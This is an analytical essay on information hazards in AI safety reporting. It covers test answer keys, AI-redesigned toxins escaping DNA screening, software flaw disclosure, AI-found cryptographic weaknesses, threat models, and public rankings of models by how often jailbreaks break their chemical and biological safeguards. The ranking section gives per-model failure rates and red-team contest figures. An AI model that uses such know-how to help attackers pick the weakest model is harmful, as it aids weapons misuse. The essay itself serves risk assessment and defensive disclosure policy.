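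SecureBio points out that all the techniques in the test are standard methods that scientists use every day for beneficial research, so the answers are not recipes for weapons. The answers could still help an attacker, because they put some tacit knowledge into writing and are hard to find elsewhere, since SecureBio kept only questions that could not be answered with a web search. A better test of this kind therefore has a more hazardous answer key. Many of WMDP's biology questions, by contrast, came from open-access papers, so their answers were already public.

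Better models reduce the value of the answer key but don't eliminate it. GPT-5.5 can answer about half the questions correctly, but a novice who asks it cannot tell which answers are right without the experts' answer key.

### Publishing a finding and restricting its data

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for sequences that could produce something dangerous. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls synthesis a key choke point, because it is where a digital design becomes a physical object. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in October 2025, reported a gap in this screening. The researchers used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer, and screening software failed to recognise thousands of the redesigned versions.

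The researchers did not make any of the proteins. Before publishing, they worked with partners from several sectors to develop and deploy updated screening software. On average, the updated tools caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work like the originals.

The paper disclosed that the gap had existed and how well the repair worked. The sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that controls access in tiers according to how hazardous the material is. Researchers who want it must say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. IBBIS can lift restrictions if the risk subsides, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS can no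 longer do the job.

This procedure avoids much of the trouble in the botulinum case, where secrecy delayed the discovery that the danger had been overestimated. Qualified scientists can check the work of Wittmann and colleagues without the sequences being released to everyone. DNA companies that had no part in the project can also learn from the paper that they need to update their screening. The protection is imperfect because it depends on the committee's judgement and on approved users keeping their promises, and a user could copy the files.

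### What happens after a software flaw becomes public

Software security has better evidence than biology on how attackers respond to disclosure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied 328 software flaws using 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers. Honeypots have no legitimate users, so attacks on them are easier to identify than attacks on an ordinary network. The researchers counted attacks during nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003, and compared the change in attacks on a flaw after publication with the change for flaws that were still secret.

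Publishing a flaw without a patch added an average of 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks by 0.48 a day. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw, which also reveals that the flaw exists, increased attacks by 0.25 a day, but this increase was not statistically significant.

These averages are less reliable than they look. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws during the study, and the entire 0.74 comes from the first three of the eight comparisons between periods, all from before February 2003. In the other five, the average effect of publication was close to zero. Using a regression to adjust for differences between flaws, the researchers estimated that publication added only about 0.11 attacks a day, and that patched flaws attracted more attacks than public flaws without a patch. When they also accounted for the time since publication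 and patching, they again found that a patch for a known flaw reduced attacks. The honeypots recorded attempts, not damage, and probably missed many of the more sophisticated attacks.

The study also found that a patch can be a data hazard. On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication when there was no patch and 16 days after when there was one. Arora and colleagues inferred that patches help attackers develop exploits faster by revealing information about the flaw, since a patch changes the part of the program that contains it.

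A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that became public through full disclosure with flaws whose disclosure was limited. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and to more of the target population, and it increased the risk of a first attack. According to a Temple University course summary of what appears to be the same study, the total number of attacks did not change, but they came earlier in the life of a flaw, which then stopped being useful sooner. Earlier attacks can still do more damage, because fewer users will have installed a fix.

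Attackers now exploit published flaws much sooner. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measured the time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 days in a year, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. Faster listing by the government could explain some of the change. But attackers also exploited more newly disclosed serious flaws, with 146 in 2025 compared with 71 in 2024. Mechler and Lister's *Cloud Threat Horizons* also reports that the gap between disclosure and active exploitation shrank from weeks to days in the second half of 2025.

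Working code shortens the gap further. Researchers publish proof-of-concept code to demonstrate that a flaw is real. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, reports the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attackers exploited 91% of flaws with such public code within 48 hours. In the fastest case, they began 35 minutes after the code appeared, which left defenders almost no time to respond. The 91% presumably describes a selected group of flaws, since Rapid7 reported that only 0.8% of disclosed flaws were exploited.

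Disclosure does not cause every fast attack. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which means that attackers typically exploited flaws before disclosure. The figure therefore cannot measure what disclosure adds. When an attack comes first, publication gives the first attackers nothing new, though it may help others join them, and it warns defenders about an attack already under way.

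AI is also making it harder to separate safe information from hazardous details. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a system that analyses patches to generate attacks. Sometimes an attacker may not need the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of what it was about. The programmer could have used it well before the public patch was available. A developer that announces a serious flaw in a named program but withholds the technical details may therefore have disclosed enough for someone else to find it. Until a fix is ready, a safer announcement would also leave out the program's name.

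### Why software hazards expire and biological ones may not

Arora and colleagues included a simple model of why attackers lose interest in a flaw. If an attacker launches k attacks on randomly chosen computers, the expected number of successes is:

**Expected successes = k × n × (1 − θ)**

Here n is the share of computers that have the flaw, and θ is the share of users who have correctly installed the patch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone attacks 1,000 computers and 20% run the flawed program. With no patches installed, the attacker can expect 200 successes. If 90% of users install the patch, the number falls to 20, and if everyone does, it falls to zero, even though the instructions are as accurate as before.

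The hazard therefore depends on how many people have installed the fix, and releasing one may briefly increase it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. Rapid7's median time from a flaw's publication to its addition to the government's list is five days. The two figures come from different samples, but together they suggest that many systems remain exposed for weeks.

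For weaknesses in AI models, θ depends on who runs the model. θ can go from zero to one in a single step when the model runs only on the developer's servers, but may never reach one if people have downloaded copies. If the technique for exploiting a weakness also works on other companies' models, the developer might need to keep it private even after fixing its own model. Meanwhile, it could warn those companies through a private channel, such as the one at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

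A developer has little security reason to withhold the details of a software flaw once nearly everyone has a working fix. The details may still embarrass the company by showing how basic the mistake was or how long it went unnoticed, but they offer little help to an attacker. A promise to publish them by a certain date would make it harder to use security as a permanent excuse. The date should give slow users time to install the fix, and the developer should check whether similar flaws remain in other products before publishing.

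Biological data has no equivalent of a software patch. If someone publishes the genetic sequence of a virus that can infect people, a vaccine or drug can reduce the harm, but developing, manufacturing and distributing it may take years. Some pathogens have no effective treatment. The sequence stays accurate in the meantime, and nobody can recall the copies.

Wittmann and colleagues repaired the screening software, but a redesigned sequence that would make a working toxin is still hazardous if someone can order it from a company with outdated screening or make it without placing an order. Even the updated tools missed about 3% of the most worrying sequences.

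A developer can often tie publication of a software flaw to the progress of repairs. With biological data there may be no such date, so it makes sense to review the restriction periodically and relax it if a countermeasure becomes widely available or the danger proves smaller than expected. The number of questions in a biology test, the grading method and the model's score don't need the same caution, since none of them contains the data.

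## Idea hazards: proof that a model can do something dangerous

A developer can keep every test answer, transcript and line of code private and still help attackers by revealing that an attack can work. People considering a long search for a way to do harm usually don't know whether there is anything to find, so they may never start or may give up after a few failures. After a credible announcement that someone else has succeeded, they know that their own effort could succeed too.

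Suppose someone would gain V from a successful attack and would have to spend C looking for a method. They have reason to try if:

**p × V > C**

Here p is their estimate of the chance that the search will succeed. As an invented example, let V be 100 and C be 30. Someone who puts p at 0.2 expects to gain 20 for a cost of 30, and doesn't search. If an announcement raises p to 0.9, the expected gain is 90 and the search looks worthwhile, even though the announcement contained no method. This raises N in the formula for added harm. It may also raise Δp, because people who were already searching are less likely to stop early.

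The effect depends on how surprising the news is. Someone who already put p at 0.85 was going to search anyway.

### What scores and threshold decisions prove

An evaluation score is evidence that a model can do something, but outsiders usually learn little from it when they can test the same model themselves. They learn more from scores for versions they can't use. If a model without safeguards does well on a virology test, attackers learn that the public version has capabilities worth bypassing its safeguards to reach. If an unreleased model does well, a rival laboratory learns that such a model can be built. In both cases, the score doesn't show which questions the model got right.

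A threshold decision is even less specific. When Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, it did not identify a weapon or a step at which the model helps. The decision was also partly a precaution, so an attacker can't treat it as proof that the model can help.

A narrow result, such as a model doing one task that used to require a specialist, can save much more work. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to use a model in an attack and only one of them works. Someone who tests them in random order will need about 500 tries on average. The news that one of them works may keep the person from giving up, but it doesn't shorten the list. Naming the right one cuts the 500 tries to one. A hint that narrows the field to ten candidates leaves five or six tries, so it saves nearly as much work.

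The saving is smaller when success is common. If 50 of the 1,000 ways work, a random search takes about 20 tries, so naming one that works saves about 19. Published failures also save some effort, but usually not much. If only one of the 1,000 ways works, ruling out ten that fail saves about five tries.

A developer therefore has little security reason to hide that a model crossed a broad threshold, though the news could hurt the company if customers or regulators reacted badly. A finding that a specific task has become feasible deserves more caution, and the developer can often report it in more general terms.

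### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

In December 2026 two AI developers announced a dangerous result about public-key cryptography and withheld the details. Public-key cryptography lets computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key and check each other's signatures. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody is supposed to be able to solve in a reasonable time. Much of the internet uses RSA or elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore issued post-quantum standards based on different problems. The move to them was slow. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that an executive order in June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish.

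The general idea that AI might find weaknesses in cryptography was already public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In September, Pimpale's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) warned that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption. According to the timeline in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on November 25 that he was virtually certain the AI companies had startling cryptographic results they hadn't published. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions other clues, including vague social media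 posts by employees.

On December 2 the NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and for protecting classified systems, issued a joint statement with two other government cybersecurity offices. It confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

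| Question | What the companies disclosed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| What is weak? | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | The names of the algorithms |
| What kind of weakness is it? | A weakness in the underlying mathematics that has always existed | The methods for finding or exploiting it |
| Who found it? | Researchers at both companies, separately, while testing unreleased models | Which models, and whether both companies found the same weakness |
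| When? | In recent months | The exact discovery timelines |
| How serious is it? | Not an immediate threat to the public | What an attack would cost and how long it would take |
| What are they doing about it? | Moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and critical systems earlier | Details of the new safeguards on their models |

The companies said explicitly that they were not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines. They passed over the other omissions in silence.

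They gave no separate reason for withholding the timelines. Exact dates could help a rival estimate how much work the search took and how capable a model it required. They would also let outsiders check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". Withholding the dates could therefore protect the public from attackers and the companies from criticism. Someone who had seen the dates could attest to whether the reports were prompt without publishing the dates themselves.

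### How the agencies described the threat

The US agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". But in a separate press release the same day, the NSA said that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

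Both descriptions can be true, because a threat that is not "immediate and widespread" may still be immediate for a few valuable targets, or become widespread later. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, suggests one such case, an attack that is barely practical and that few organisations could afford to run. Valsorda, an engineer who maintains a widely used cryptography library, thought the agencies had written the calmer statement for the general public.

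Other officials added little. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. NIST told organisations to speed up their plans and promised an earlier date for retiring the old standards. But Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings.

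These statements are idea hazards because they establish that a weakness exists. They leave out the cost of an attack, which organisations would need to know to judge how urgently to act.

### How outsiders narrowed the search

None of the official documents identified the weak algorithms, but outsiders had a short list within hours. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to look for certain algorithms in their systems. Valsorda compared this guidance with the agency's earlier recommendations and concluded that the discovery probably concerned 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure many ordinary web connections. He also inferred that the attack would run on conventional computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without major progress in quantum hardware, and the agencies had not mentioned any.

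His reasoning was plausible but not conclusive. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them had approval for US national security systems anyway. The list could therefore partly reflect existing policy. Other clues soon supported his inference. On December 3 Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from P-256, one of the curves on Valsorda's list. Soghoian reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than most people do. Cook (2026) observed in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that the rumours had gone from vague to specific by December 5.

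This narrowed attackers' search, much like cutting a list of 1,000 candidates to a handful. It probably saved them less work than that comparison suggests, because elliptic curves and RSA protect so much traffic that any serious codebreaker would have started with them.

Not all defenders needed the narrower information. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. That warning covers more algorithms and reveals less about the discovery, and anyone who can install the post-quantum standards can follow it. The narrower guidance helps organisations that cannot switch yet. For example, the NSA suggested larger RSA keys as a stopgap, which would be poor advice if RSA were the main problem. But telling these organisations which old algorithm is safer also gives attackers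 a clue about which is weaker.

### The lattice papers

Many people confused the secret discoveries with research on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published in full on November 30. Lattice cryptography includes two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The title of one paper had already leaked. According to Mowshowitz, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on the paper, posted an unsalted hash of its title on November 29. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. Nobody can read the text from it, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches. Someone had recovered the title by the next morning. Adding a long random string to the title before hashing it, known as salting, would have prevented this if Hoskinson had kept the string secret.

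The main paper gives an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve some of the problems behind the two standards faster than earlier methods. It is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and is still far slower than existing methods for keys of normal size. Anthropic tried to turn it into a practical threat and could not. The other three papers increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, a related type of lattice that the two standards do not use.

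Outside experts agreed that the immediate danger was small. Goldwasser wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Before the papers appeared, Schneier had warned in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) that even a result that astonishes cryptographers may be far from breaking real traffic.

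Anthropic showed drafts to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers, then released the proofs so that others could test them. This was reasonable for a result with a Δp close to zero. Secrecy would have done harm, because the government was about to tell everyone to adopt lattice-based standards, and rumours of a hidden attack would have given people a reason to wait.

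The papers still carry some idea hazard. Anthropic said that the main result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, on which both standards depend, and called it a limited signal that someone might find weaknesses in them. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect attacks to improve. The papers give a starting point to hostile researchers and also to the people who would design a replacement.

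Anthropic published all the details of the lattice result, which nobody can use today, but it and OpenAI revealed only the idea behind the other discoveries and withheld the details.

### Did the announcement help defenders more?

Unlike a software patch, the remedy for the cryptographic weaknesses does not point attackers to the flaw, because the replacement standards use different mathematics and NIST had already published them. Defenders can switch to those standards knowing only that the weaknesses exist, while attackers still have to find the method. This difference is the best argument for what the companies and the government did.

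The case against the announcement is that it revealed to rival laboratories and hostile governments that a search would succeed, that AI models could help, and that they should look for a flaw in the mathematics rather than in someone's software. The announcement was also unusually credible. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview with Paoletto (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

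One way to compare the two effects is to estimate how long systems will be exposed:

**Exposed period = M − A**

Systems are exposed if a hostile group finds a working attack before defenders finish replacing the old algorithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without an announcement defenders would finish in 60 months and attackers would succeed in 36, leaving systems exposed for 24 months. If the announcement cuts the defenders' time to 30 months and the attackers' to 24, exposure falls to six months. But if defenders respond slowly and take 55 months, while attackers still take 24, exposure rises to 31 months. The announcement reduces exposure only if it speeds up defenders by more months than it speeds up attackers.

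Large technology companies appear to have responded quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their migrations forward by several years, and Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined them on December 2 in backing a faster transition. Smaller organisations may take much longer, and they depend on suppliers to update their equipment.

The calculation also leaves out two harms. First, the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. Migration cannot protect messages they have already copied, so any announcement that brings an attack forward also lets them read those messages sooner. Second, Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade on the scale of the Year 2000 effort, without the years of planning and testing, could take important systems offline.

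Silence might have been better if the secret had not leaked. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. By late November, however, rumours had already given attackers much of the idea, while defenders had no official advice to act on. Confirmation then gave attackers less new information than it would have in the summer, and it gave managers a reason to spend money on migration. The announcement was probably justified, though that depends on how many organisations outside the technology industry follow the advice in time.

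### What two discoveries imply about a third

Anthropic and OpenAI explained their urgency by pointing to the risk that others would make the same discoveries, since laboratories outside the United States also do AI research. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports their argument, because a discovery that two groups make within months of each other probably does not depend on one person's rare insight.

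The companies did not say they had found the same weakness. If they found the same one, sufficiently capable models may tend to find it. If they found different weaknesses, there may be more of them than anyone thought, and another group could find a third. Both possibilities suggest that secrecy will delay further discoveries for only a limited time.

It's harder to say how much time, partly because the public hears about successes and not about failed searches. A rough estimate comes from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for judging the chance of another success after only a few trials:

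**Chance of success next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)**

Here s is the number of successes and n is the number of attempts. If only two laboratories tried and both succeeded, the estimated chance that the next comparable laboratory will succeed is 3/4. If six tried and two succeeded, it is 3/8. Nobody outside the laboratories has published the number of attempts.

Even with a correct count, the result would not be a forecast, because the formula treats attempts as similar and independent. The two companies train their models on much of the same scientific literature and may have used similar approaches, so their attempts may not be independent. A laboratory with a weaker model might have almost no chance of success this year and a good chance next year. The formula also does not account for a group that begins its search because of the announcement and therefore knows more than the first two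 did when they started.

Withholding the companies' methods can still help when rediscovery is likely. If a rival needs another year to find them, defenders have that year to replace their systems. A high chance of rediscovery also strengthens the case for looking for weaknesses early. Goldwasser distinguishes caution about disclosing discoveries from slowing discovery itself, and argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. The two companies cited this argument in defence of their testing. It supports searching for weaknesses better than it supports any particular level of secrecy afterwards, and outsiders still have to take the companies' and the government's word that the secrecy is temporary and necessary.

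### When the details become cheap

AI can make it riskier to reveal a general result while withholding the details, which developers have often assumed is safe. That assumption is good when the details take most of an attacker's effort, but AI can reduce their share. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack takes 10 units of effort for search, 80 for details and 10 for execution. Revealing the idea removes the search, which is 10% of the total. If AI reduces the details to 8 units, revealing the idea removes about 36%.

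| Situation | Search | Details | Execution | Total cost | Cost once the idea is public | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| AI supplies most details | 10 | 8 | 10 | 28 | 18 | 36% |
| AI supplies most details, but execution is hard | 10 | 8 | 200 | 218 | 208 | 5% |
| AI makes search cheap as well | 1 | 8 | 10 | 19 | 18 | 5% |

The attacker saves 10 units in both of the first two cases, but the number of people the saving affects is different. Without AI, someone with a budget of 20 could not afford the attack even with the idea. Once AI has reduced the cost of working out the details, the attack costs 28, which is still over budget. Publishing the idea lowers the cost to 18, which the person can afford.

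Software provides the clearest example so far. The programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea did not need the details that a careful announcement would leave out. A rival that knows where to look for a cryptographic weakness could similarly ask a model to work out the mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening their safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards do not cover other laboratories' models or models that people can download and run themselves.

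The 36% figure assumes that the announcement removes all the search effort, which only a narrow result would do. A broad result, such as a decision that a model has crossed a biology threshold, might remove a tenth of that effort, so the saving would be under 4%.

Carrying out the attack can also be the hardest part. In the table's third case, AI has made the details easy to work out, but the attacker still has to spend 200 on execution, so the idea saves only about 5%. The novice trial in a physical laboratory suggested that much biological work is like this. If Valsorda's reading is right, the cryptographic attacks may be like this for now too, since only a few organisations could pay for the computing. That would change if someone found a cheaper version of the attack.

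In the last row, AI can find promising routes by itself. Knowing the idea then saves an attacker little work, because they could soon have got it by asking a model. General results are therefore most hazardous while AI is good at filling in details but still needs people to tell it where to look. It is unclear whether this is still true in cryptography, because the companies have not said whether their researchers or the models chose the targets of the December discoveries.

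## Attention hazards: threat models and rankings of vulnerable models

An attention hazard helps an attacker by pointing out which known facts matter. It may contain nothing new, unlike an idea hazard, which proves that something is possible.

Imagine an adversary who has heard of 50 ways to cause serious harm. Only two of them would work, and there is time to investigate five. For an adversary who chooses at random:

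**Chance of including a working route = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)**

Here n is the number of routes on the list, m is the number that work, k is the number the adversary can investigate, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 50 routes, the chance is 19%. If defenders publish the ten routes that worry them most, and both working routes are among them, the chance rises to 78%, even though the list has no instructions and every entry was already public. If neither working route is on the published list, an adversary who investigates only the listed routes has no chance.

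Repeated warnings about a threat draw less and less new attention to it. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times article from April, describes transcripts, shared by scientists, in which chatbots explain how to obtain genetic material and turn it into a weapon. Newspapers had covered this worry for years, so another article probably drew few people to the general idea. The transcripts themselves are a separate hazard because they may contain usable details.

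### The al-Zawahiri memo

The best-known evidence that defenders' worries can guide an enemy comes from a computer used mainly by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, bought it along with a second computer, both stolen from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul on November 12, 2001, the night before the city fell (ArtsJournal, 2004). He described what he found in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive*, published in The Atlantic in 2004.

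One file was a message about a book on chemical and biological weapons, which al-Zawahiri wrote on April 15, 1999 to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military commander. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how simple they were to make from easily available materials. *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* reproduces the message and dates the start of the group's weapons programme to the following month. The programme had the code name "Yogurt" and a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

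Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent this explanation. Still, the explanation rests on a single document, and he may have misjudged his organisation's motives. Harmouch (2026) attributes al-Qaeda's work on such weapons to a long-standing ambition that its leaders regarded as an obligation. Asked about chemical and nuclear arms in a December 1998 interview, bin Laden had called acquiring weapons to defend Muslims a religious duty. The warnings may therefore have affected which weapons al-Qaeda tried to make, or how easy it expected the work to be, more than whether it wanted such weapons.

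The programme also failed, and al-Qaeda never used a biological weapon. In *Al Qaeda is said to focus again on WMD* (Los Angeles Times, 2008), the RAND analyst John Parachini explained that the group found it hard to assemble the industrial facilities and people with the right expertise. The tiny budget suggests that its leaders had believed the warnings about how simple the work was. The most encouraging part of those warnings may have been exaggerated, in which case it was not an information hazard under Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information. In the formula for added harm, the warnings may have added one group to N, but that group's chance of success stayed close to zero.

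### How much detail a threat model gives away

AI developers write down similar worries in their threat models. How much a published one would help an attacker depends on its detail.

| Level of detail | What the threat model contains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| General | A type of actor, a broad class of weapon and the claim that AI might help | Little beyond what newspapers report |
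| Scenario | One kind of actor attempting one kind of attack, with reasons to worry about it | A shorter list of options |
| Bottlenecks | The hardest steps in that attack and the ones AI could make easier | A guide to where effort and AI assistance would pay off |
| Fully specified | The agent, the materials, the order of the steps and ways around each obstacle | Most of a plan |

The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic was testing whether its models could help people with little expertise carry out the core work behind a biological threat. Publishing a threat model this general is safe, since people with little expertise already know that they need help.

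*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from GovAI, examines "lone wolf epidemic terrorism", in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. This scenario draws attention to viruses, but the report calls it just one narrow pathway and notes that anthrax and state programmes need their own analysis. Readers therefore cannot treat the report as a ranking of all the options.

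A document can also discuss bottlenecks without saying how to overcome them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may reduce the expertise people need to operate specialised biology software and may help users rebuild functions that developers restricted or removed. An attacker learns from this that the restrictions might fail, but not which tool to rebuild or how.

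An attention hazard can become a data hazard when a threat model describes bottlenecks. Reviews of biological risk routinely mention that laboratory skill is a bottleneck. But if a threat model names a step that usually fails, explains why and adds that a chatbot can diagnose the problem, it has started to give troubleshooting advice. Before publication, an editor could ask what someone already attempting the attack would do differently after reading the passage. If that person would change a material or skip a step, the passage is a data hazard.

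Numbers can have the same effect. If a developer publishes its estimate of a novice's chance of completing each stage of an attack, readers can tell from the lowest number where outside help would be most valuable, even if the text describes every stage vaguely. Similar estimates for several attacks would let readers rank them. A developer can publish the range for the overall risk and share the figures for each stage only with specialists who need to check them, much as the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends for fully specified threat models.

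General threat models are worth publishing partly because outsiders can see what they omit. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic prioritized biology and ran no evaluations of chemical risk. That gap could embarrass Anthropic, but knowing about it gave little help to a would-be poisoner, who could have asked the model about chemistry anyway. By September 2026 chemists were taking part in the company's red teaming.

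### The decision to publish the mirror-life warning

In December 2024 a group of scientists published a threat model for mirror bacteria, which nobody had built. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things make their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

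Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in Science, that immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either, so mirror bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants. The researchers recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders not support such work. A technical report of about 300 pages set out the evidence, including how close scientists were to building a mirror bacterium.

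Biologists had discussed mirror organisms for years, so the main hazard was the attention that an article in a leading journal would bring. The article described a curiosity few people had thought about as a possible cause of mass death, and a government looking for new weapons could have noticed.

Publication was still reasonable for several reasons. The group thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances, so publishing gave attackers almost nothing they could use. The people most likely to create them first were well-meaning scientists who had not recognised the danger. Adamala and some of the others had worked towards mirror cells. A private warning could not have reached every laboratory and funder, and it would have been hard to persuade a whole field to abandon a goal without explaining why.

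The danger is that the warning will still be available when the technology gets easier, so the intervening years help only if governments and funders use them to set limits. In the al-Qaeda case, by contrast, defenders warned about weapons they described as already easy to make.

AI developers rarely have a decade between recognising a danger and building a model that could create it. They can still publish a general description of the danger before any such model exists. Published a year later, the same description could direct attackers to a working tool.

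### Rankings of models by how easily they break

Attackers who want help from AI also have to choose a model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes failure rates for the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models. The security company sends each model attacks that seek help with weapons, some in a single message and others over several turns, and reports the chance that one attempt will break the safeguards. These were the latest results for three models released in mid-November 2026:

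| Model | Chemical safeguards: failures per attempt | Biological safeguards: failures per attempt | Average attempts before a biological failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 34 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 16 |

The last column is one divided by the failure rate, which assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and attempts don't affect each other. Real attackers learn from unsuccessful attempts, and a company may suspend their accounts. A failure means only that the model gave a prohibited response, which may be wrong or useless.

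Gray Swan collects many of its attacks through public contests that offer cash prizes and keep the models anonymous. It says it keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. Withholding them also denies attackers a collection of working prompts. According to the launch announcement that IT Business Net carried in 2026, *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company pays for these evaluations itself and keeps editorial control. It also sells private evaluations to AI laboratories, so it has published a conflict-of-interest policy.

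A contest in the second half of November gives some idea of how much effort a ranking could save an attacker. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of those messages broke a model's safeguards. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest, and Gray Swan names both. At the overall rate, an attacker would need about 36 messages on average to succeed once. Against the easiest model, the attacker would need about nine, which saves 27 messages, or perhaps an hour of typing.

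But these averages may not apply to beginners. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, although participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages. Some may have quit after a handful of messages, but skill probably still matters a great deal. An unskilled attacker might save far more than an hour by learning which model is easiest to break, or might fail with all of them.

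A ranking of vulnerable models is more hazardous if it also shows which ones give good answers, because a model with weak safeguards is a poor choice for an attacker if it is bad at biology. The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing undue attention to models that both are especially good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. Leaving ability out of the ranking gives only modest protection, however, because anyone can compare failure rates with published capability scores.

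### Whether rankings make weak developers improve

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, argues for naming models. An attacker refused by one chatbot will probably try several others, so public safety depends heavily on the weakest capable model. Developers had mostly compared each model with its own predecessor, which doesn't show whether a rival's safeguards are better. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* also notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models.

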